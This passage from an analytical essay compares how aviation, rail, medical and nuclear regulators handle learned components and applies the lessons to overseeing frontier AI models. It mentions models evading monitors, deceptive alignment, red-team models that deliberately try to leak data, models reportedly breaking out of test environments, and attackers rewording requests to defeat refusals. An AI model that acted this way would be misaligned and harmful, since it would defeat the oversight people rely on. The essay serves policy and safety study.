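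In operating experience, reactors are closer to Concorde than to an ordinary jetliner. If the 400 or so reactors operating in 2011 had all run without pause for 55 years, they would have accumulated fewer than 200 million hours, far short of the billions needed to check a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Their designs also differ so much that the record of one reactor is weak evidence about another. Britain's use of a diverse backup and a cap on reliability claims for software can be seen as partly addressing this problem, since both reduce how much anyone has to know about the software.

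Downer's account supports starting learned components at low criticality and building a record. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would accumulate the 300,000 hours needed at DAL C in about five weeks and the 30 million needed at DAL B in ten years, but DAL A would take 1,000 years.

This calculation assumes that the component stays the same and that someone notices every failure. Engineers can compare two wings and judge how much of the old record still applies, but they have no accepted way to do this for two neural networks. Retraining may therefore restart the count. Durand hopes for rules that allow periodic updates without full recertification, which would make this question pressing. Failures can also go unnoticed, because a pilot who never sees the other aircraft won't report that the camera missed it too.

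Downer discusses several objections. The historian Edward Constant observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time", whatever sceptics think of engineers' tests. Downer accepts this for ordinary engineering but not for extremely low failure rates. Another objection is that aviation is less conservative than Downer suggests, because Slayton and Spinardi found that many engineers saw the move to composite airframes as radical. Downer replies that manufacturers had already tried composites in military aircraft, and that the engineers' reaction shows how cautious the industry is. This reply weakens Downer's theory, because almost any successful change could then count as a small one.

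A stable design also does not protect against manufacturing mistakes. Downer, in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, describes how a Boeing 737 lost a fuselage panel in flight, although the 737 is among the longest-running airliner designs. The theory explains little about medicine, where the FDA accepts devices with short records because it tolerates much higher error rates.

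### MacKenzie on proof and trust

If experience accumulates too slowly, a developer might try to prove mathematically that a system is safe. *Proof and the computer* (MacKenzie, 1996) describes two ideas of proof among people who do this for computer systems. A formal proof follows explicit rules of logic at every step, while a rigorous argument convinces trained mathematicians. Each draws on the authority of a different discipline. MacKenzie, a sociologist, argues that specialists should resist the temptation to claim certainty, even though commerce and regulation unintentionally encourage them to do so.

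Engineers can check by logic that Julian and Kochenderfer's safety proof for collision-avoidance networks follows from its assumptions, but they have to judge whether real aircraft move as the proof assumes. A regulator then has to decide whose judgement to accept. In medicine, doctors had long agreed to measure a test by its sensitivity and specificity, so the FDA could rely on their methods. Experts have no comparable agreement about neural networks in aviation or rail. Christensen and colleagues cite a review concluding that no single method is enough at every criticality level. Formal proof, runtime monitors and restrictions on a system's design each meet only some of the objectives, so someone has to decide when a combination is good enough.

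MacKenzie's approach helps explain why EASA makes no exception for small networks that engineers can analyse completely. The mathematical tools exist, but EASA and the industry have not agreed on what a proof has to show. Similarly, CENELEC is waiting for mature, widely accepted standards before it reconsiders its ratings.

One objection is that the main obstacle is practical. *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks*, Clayton's review of MacKenzie's later book *Mechanizing Proof*, describes the book as an account of how program verification came "to promise so much and deliver so little". It stresses that proofs are laborious while specifications and code keep changing. Complete proof methods for neural networks are similarly impractical because they are too slow. Trust can also come from evidence, not only professional authority. For example, the gap between IDx-DR's laboratory and clinical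 results is a good reason to trust clinical trials more than laboratory tests.

### Too few cases, and not independent

Seven true-or-false explanations can combine in 128 ways, but there are only five regimes to compare. Several of the explanations also occur together. Retinal screening needs a small sample, causes harm slowly and replaces an examination that many patients never have, and its maker works under outcome-based law. Reactor shutdown differs in severity, demand and alternatives at once, so comparing the two cannot show which difference matters most.

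The regimes also influence each other. The FAA and EASA review some products together, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that they have pledged to make full use of an agreement that helps each accept the other's findings. The ED-324 committee drew on a French white paper covering aerospace, rail and cars, and on safety guidance for autonomous systems. Rail researchers cite EASA, and workshop participants have suggested the FDA and the FAA as models for the NRC. If two regimes set similar limits, one may have learned from the other, so the fact that EASA and the aviation committee agree on DAL C counts as little more than one observation.

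Missing applications are another problem, because nobody can observe how a nuclear regulator would have ruled on a machine learning shutdown system that no company proposed. The FDA's record has the opposite bias, because its public list includes the devices it authorised but omits those whose makers gave up.

Some future decisions would provide better evidence. A certificate for PilotEye would show that regulators can accept a perception system at DAL C even without an algorithm to compare it with. An application for obstacle detection at SIL 1 would test whether CENELEC's advice or the difficulty of producing evidence has been keeping learned components off the railways. In nuclear power, the most informative case would be a reactor without operators that needed a learned component for a safety task conventional logic could not perform. Severity would still count against the component,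 but testing would be feasible.

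## What the cases imply for overseeing frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which today are mainly large language models that companies sell as chatbots and as agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Across the four sectors, a component's criticality explained regulators' decisions better than its sector did. To grade criticality, engineers must know what a component does and what happens when it fails. Nobody can state either for a general-purpose model that drafts a letter for one customer and rewrites a bank's software for the next.

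### What a general-purpose model lacks

| What regulators rely on | Example from the four sectors | A frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| A single intended function | IDx-DR gives one yes-or-no answer about the retina | Users choose the function with each request |
| A bounded operational design domain | A runway detector for paved runways in daylight | The model accepts almost any text, and the developer's terms of use forbid some requests without preventing them |
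| A stable design with a service record | Airliners that change slowly from one generation to the next | Developers often replace a model within months, and the new one may have new abilities |
| An independent fallback | The secondary shutdown system at Sizewell B | Often another language model, or a person who cannot check every action |

The lack of a defined function causes the most trouble, because regulators need one to interpret the other evidence. The FDA could accept that IDx-DR missed one in eight patients with the disease because it knew what the software was for, how much harm a miss did and what happened to patients who had no screening. The same error rate can't show whether a frontier model is acceptable when its answers may go into a school essay or a surgical plan.

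Without a bounded domain, statistical testing also proves less. Suppose testers send a model 30,000 requests for help with a crime and it refuses them all. By the 3/*n* rule, it complies with fewer than one in 10,000 requests drawn in the same way, at 95% confidence. But an attacker does not draw requests at random. If each new wording had a one in 10,000 chance of working and a program tried 10,000 of them, the chance of at least one success would be

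1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The conditions that make a runway detector fail occur by chance, but people deliberately search for inputs that make a language model fail. An attacker who found wording that worked could reuse it and share it.

Frontier models gain experience faster than any aircraft. If a model answers a billion requests a day, a fault that occurs once in 100 million requests will appear about ten times a day, and the developer can correct it if someone notices. But a catastrophe has to be prevented the first time. A year without one shows, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about three a year, and even that assumes the model did not change during the year.

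A company can supply much of what a general model lacks by building a narrow product on it. UpDoc, the insulin software, has a stated purpose, a defined group of patients and a fixed algorithm that calculates the dose, so the FDA could judge it largely by existing methods. Those methods are much less useful for judging the model itself, or uses that involve no separate product, such as an agent working inside the company that developed it.

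### Approval before release

The usual precedent in debates about approving AI models is the FDA, particularly its review of new drugs, which requires more evidence than its clearance of most devices. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws lessons from the FDA for foundation models, and the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) does so for AI more generally.

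The main attraction of requiring approval before sale is that the maker has to prove its product safe. The AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do* contrasts this with enforcement after a product is on sale. Enforcement leaves the hardest work to agencies and others with few resources, people who can attract publicity are more likely to get redress, and action often comes long after the harm. Late action would be particularly harmful with a frontier model whose weights the developer has published, because nobody can recall the copies.

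In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine approval regulation, which they describe as government licensing that depends on required experiments. They find that a simple version would fit frontier AI badly. Regulators would struggle to define the product, since the thing to approve could be a model, the chatbot built on it or a customer's modified copy. They would also be deeply uncertain about which harms to test for. Harms could spread beyond the user, and responsibility is divided among many companies. A drug trial avoids most of these problems by measuring an agreed outcome in patients with a particular disease. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, and they expect better testing and experience with other AI rules to overcome some of the difficulties.

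*Certified Safe* (2024) argues that approval regulation deserves serious consideration. It separates urgent preparations from others that a government should make before it applies approval to frontier models. Experience in the four sectors suggests that preparing first matters. An agency that must decide on products before it has a method for assessing them can approve them on thin evidence, as the FDA has done with devices that had no clinical performance study, or it can take years, as the FAA and EASA have with PilotEye.

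The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* points out that the FDA judges a drug's safety and effectiveness together, whereas AI policy has concentrated on risk and paid too little attention to whether systems work. A licensing agency would find this hard to correct for a general-purpose model, because the developer claims no particular benefit to weigh against the risk. The agency might instead compare each model with those already on sale, which would allow models to get gradually worse, as the FDA's chains of predicates allow for medical devices.

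Members of the US Congress have nevertheless moved towards an approval system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which was law as of 5 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who tests models | What a developer needs before release |
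|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No licence, and no binding federal safety standard to meet |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Compliance with government safety standards |

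The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, comes closest to the FDA model. Hashim and colleagues say that its licence would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators could measure a model, but without a binding standard they would have no agreed threshold for failing it.

Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would also test models before a company used them internally. An agent can do harm on its developer's own systems long before the public can buy it. The FDA reviews medical devices mainly when a company wants to sell them, but a frontier regulator that waited until then could act too late. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would also provide civil penalties for violations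 and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

A law can also create a regulator and still leave the burden of proof on the government. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, circulated a draft bill that *Politico* published in October. According to an October report by The Next Web, the draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Requiring proof of imminent danger would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but regulators in the four sectors put the burden of proof on the company. The FDA, for example, can refuse a device because the evidence is missing, without showing that it will hurt anyone.

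The EU regulates general-purpose models but does not approve them before release. The AI Act's rules on these models began to apply in August 2025. A model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A code of practice from July 2025 offers one way to show compliance, and developers who sign it send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each such model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can act before harm occurs, but a model may already have millions of users by then.

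### Limits on capability and limits on consequences

EASA's ceiling at DAL C depends on the consequences of failure. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit. Companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and safeguards would be required before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

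Their colleague Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity as a shared measure, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the words or word fragments that actually come next, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*).

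A model that gives every correct continuation a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Better prediction lowers perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. The expression in brackets, the average of −ln *p*, is the model's loss.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures in response. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after its initial training on text. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Kaplan argues that loss therefore misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.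 A company could stop improving its model's predictions just short of the limit and use the saved computing power for reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover.

Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements alongside loss, which answers part of this criticism. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These measurements would be harder to reduce to a single limit, but they relate more directly to the danger that worries Kaplan, AI improving itself without human oversight. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations has a similar weakness to loss, because computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

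Even a perfect measure of capability would ignore consequences. Consider four uses, all of them hypothetical:

| | Failure does little harm | Failure could kill many people |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | Suggests a cruising altitude | Trips a reactor |
| Frontier model | Summarises novels | Operates a power grid |

A capability limit would restrict both uses in the bottom row and neither in the top row, while a consequence limit would restrict both in the right-hand column. For components with a known place in a system, the sectors' approach of limiting by consequence is better, since it leaves harmless uses unrestricted and still covers a small network whose failure would be dangerous.

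Consequence limits do not work when nobody knows in advance how a model will be used. If a regulator graded a general-purpose model by its worst plausible use, every frontier model would fall into the highest grade, for which aviation tolerates one failure in a billion flight hours. If the regulator graded it by the typical request instead, the grade would be far too low for a request from someone planning an attack. A capability limit avoids this choice because it depends on what the model could help anyone do. It is a crude substitute for a consequence limit, most useful for models that many people can use for anything.

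EASA's AI Levels and the FDA's proposed grid for generative AI both treat how independently a system acts separately from how much harm it could do. A regulator could do the same for agents by letting a very capable model work on stored documents but not control a power grid. The regulator would need evidence that such restrictions hold. In presenting the SAFE AI Act, Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

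### Agreeing changes in advance

Frontier developers update their models often, and a full review of every update would overwhelm a regulator or discourage useful corrections. A plan like the FDA's predetermined change control plan could cover routine changes, such as retraining a filter or correcting a known error.

As with medical devices, the developer would have to compare each version with the original as well as with its predecessor. If each update were allowed to raise the rate of dangerous answers by 10%, ten updates could raise it to about 2.6 times the rate the regulator accepted (1.1¹⁰).

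The FDA's version of a change plan requires every change to stay within the device's intended use, which excludes most of what a frontier company wants to do next. Companies build new generations of models to do new things, and they cannot always list those abilities before training. A change plan therefore suits maintaining a released model much better than developing its successor.

Some proposals deal with this by limiting the amount of change instead of its kind. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what they put into development. The center could also require a specified level of human oversight, and so could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz,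 2026) lists a similar speed limit among the principles for legislation proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Pachocki's limits also share part of the FDA's structure. As Kaplan describes them, each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a given milestone. The FDA can check whether a confidence interval for sensitivity lies above 85%, but there is no agreed test of whether people understand a model well enough. A device maker that departs from its plan breaks the law, whereas a company that abandoned a voluntary limit would mainly lose trust. The argument for the SAFE AI Act's version is that a competitor could not gain by ignoring it.

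Most of that bill would take effect only after 18 months, though the government's emergency powers would begin almost at once. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem, but 18 months is fast by the standards of the four sectors. Collins and the FAA needed more than a year to agree on a method for one small network, and EASA has been working on its rules for nearly seven years. If regulators cannot write good standards in 18 months, limits on growth would give them more time before the models those standards cover are out of date.

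### Limited claims and an independent barrier

Applying British nuclear practice to frontier AI would mean giving limited credit to a model's training. A regulator might assume that a model will comply with one dangerous request in ten, whatever the developer's tests found, and ask what other safeguards would prevent harm. An agent could have access only to the accounts it needs, or need a person's approval for every irreversible action. Companies that make DNA to order could screen their customers' orders.

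The NRC makes applicants assume that one software error can disable every copy of a system. Of the practices in the four sectors, assuming failure in this way depends least on understanding the model, and researchers have begun to adapt it to AI. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, works through an argument that an agent used inside an AI company will not leak sensitive information. A red team attacks the company's defences with versions of the model that deliberately try to leak data, and the developers measure how often their controls fail. The argument depends on whether the red team brought out the model's full ability, whether the controls work as well in real use as in the test, and whether the developers estimated the remaining risk cautiously.

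Independent safeguards are much harder to achieve for frontier AI than at Sizewell B. Developers often use a second language model to check the first one's output, and they may have trained both on similar text. A well-disguised request could therefore get past both, and multiplying their failure rates would understate the risk, as it would for a reactor's software and its backup. An attacker, or a capable model pursuing a harmful goal, can also look for ways around a monitor, whereas a reactor fault does not adapt to the protection system.

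The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). But for most kinds of misuse, AI companies have no equivalent of the signals that automatically shut down a reactor, so a person or a monitor has to notice the misuse before a shutdown. The switch also would not work on stolen or downloaded copies.

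Stopping is also not always safe. A train is safest when stopped, and a reactor when shut down and kept cool, but an aircraft in flight cannot simply stop. A model that hospitals, banks and software companies depend on is more like the aircraft. Officials would hesitate to shut it down if that immediately cut off millions of users. That is a reason to require those users to keep another way of working. The bill is still worthwhile as a minimum, because a developer that could not shut down its own system would have few other options in an emergency.

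### Safety cases and who checks them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It does not prescribe techniques, so it avoids the difficulty that EN 50716 creates for neural networks in rail. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that safety cases have become prominent in the policies of leading AI developers and in international research agendas.

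*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, 2024) describes four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model can be trusted not to cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

Arguments from inability are the easiest to test. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, published a template for making such arguments about cyberattacks. Developers identify how a model could help an attacker, turn each route into test tasks, and show that the model fails them even when experts try to get its best performance. This works like starting at low criticality, because the argument does not require anyone to understand the model's reasoning. The argument no longer holds once a model passes the test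 tasks, and the developer then has to argue from controls or from the model's trustworthiness.

The evidence is weakest for trustworthiness. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* applies methods from established safety engineering to a safety case about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing other goals, and about help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Good behaviour in a test may provide no evidence against deceptive alignment. If an honest model and a deceptive one would each pass with 99% probability, a pass does not change the odds between them. The developer needs evidence that would differ between the two, such as results from examining the model's internal workings.

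Writing a safety case can also give the people who prepare it false confidence. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) examined the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 people. The aircraft had a safety case, but the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because its type had a long record, and they missed serious fire hazards. Britain did not abandon safety cases after the accident. The better lesson is that someone with time, expertise and no stake in the answer has to try to find flaws in the argument, as reviewers did at Sizewell B for about 250 person-years.

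Outside reviewers of AI companies do not yet have comparable freedom. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, and METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. But readers cannot check the reasoning themselves. FAA issue papers have the same drawback, although in that case a public agency has seen everything and makes the decision.

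Outside evaluators will get closer access to frontier AI developers. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, according to its proposal on measurements. The White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Auditors may learn a great deal about a company that hires them, but they also have a reason to keep it as a client. The notified bodies that assess medical devices in Europe have the same conflict of interest. Evaluators employed by the government, as in the SAFE AI Act, avoid that conflict, but the government would have to compete with AI companies to recruit them.

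### Whether to create a new regime at all

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and improving quickly, but argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience here means that hospitals, software makers and power companies can withstand an attack or a failure, whatever its source.

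Experience in the nuclear sector supports resilience measures more than one might expect. A diverse backup protects a plant even if the regulator has misjudged the software, and resilience can likewise protect society if the regulator has misjudged a model. It also helps against models that no licence covers, including those with published weights. But resilience costs money, and some defences must be in place before they are needed. A software maker can repair a flaw in days, but a country cannot build vaccine production after an engineered disease has begun to spread. Someone also has to make sure that the defences exist. Power companies do not install backups solely out of caution. The British operator of Sizewell B had to satisfy an inspectorate before it could start the reactor.

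Other critics are mainly concerned with the form of a new regime. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state law, because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. Representatives Obernolte and Franklin also described uniform national standards as a way to avoid a patchwork when they presented the original FRONTIER Act in July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. Dealing with more than one set of rules does add costs, as aviation companies that work with both the FAA and EASA know. But if Congress passed a weak law that blocked stronger state ones, there would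 be nothing to fall back on.

Another option is to leave each use of AI to the regulator that already covers it. The FDA oversees particular medical AI systems as devices, as the AI Now Institute's *The Food and Drug Administration* notes, and can weigh the harm of a missed diagnosis against the harm of having no screening. A general AI agency would have to learn to make such judgments separately for medicine, railways and reactors. The EU's legislators accepted much of this argument when they let aviation and rail keep their own procedures.

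The argument for relying on sector regulators holds for products, but not for much of what makes frontier models dangerous. No sector regulator oversees an agent working inside an AI company, or a chatbot that helps someone attack a water utility. Some regulators lack the expertise, as the French rail authority says of itself. A model shared across sectors also creates a risk of common-mode failure. If an insulin product, a maintenance planner and a bank's assistant all depended on the same model, one bad update could affect all three at once, and each regulator would see only the effects in its own sector.

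The FDA's idea of master files offers a way to divide the work. A central body could examine the general-purpose model once, test it for dangerous abilities and keep a confidential file, while the sector regulators decided whether a product built on it was good enough for its purpose. The EU already has part of this arrangement, since developers of general-purpose models must give information to companies that build on them. The sector regulators would also need notice before the developer changed the model, because the evidence for an approved product describes the version of the model that the product's maker tested.
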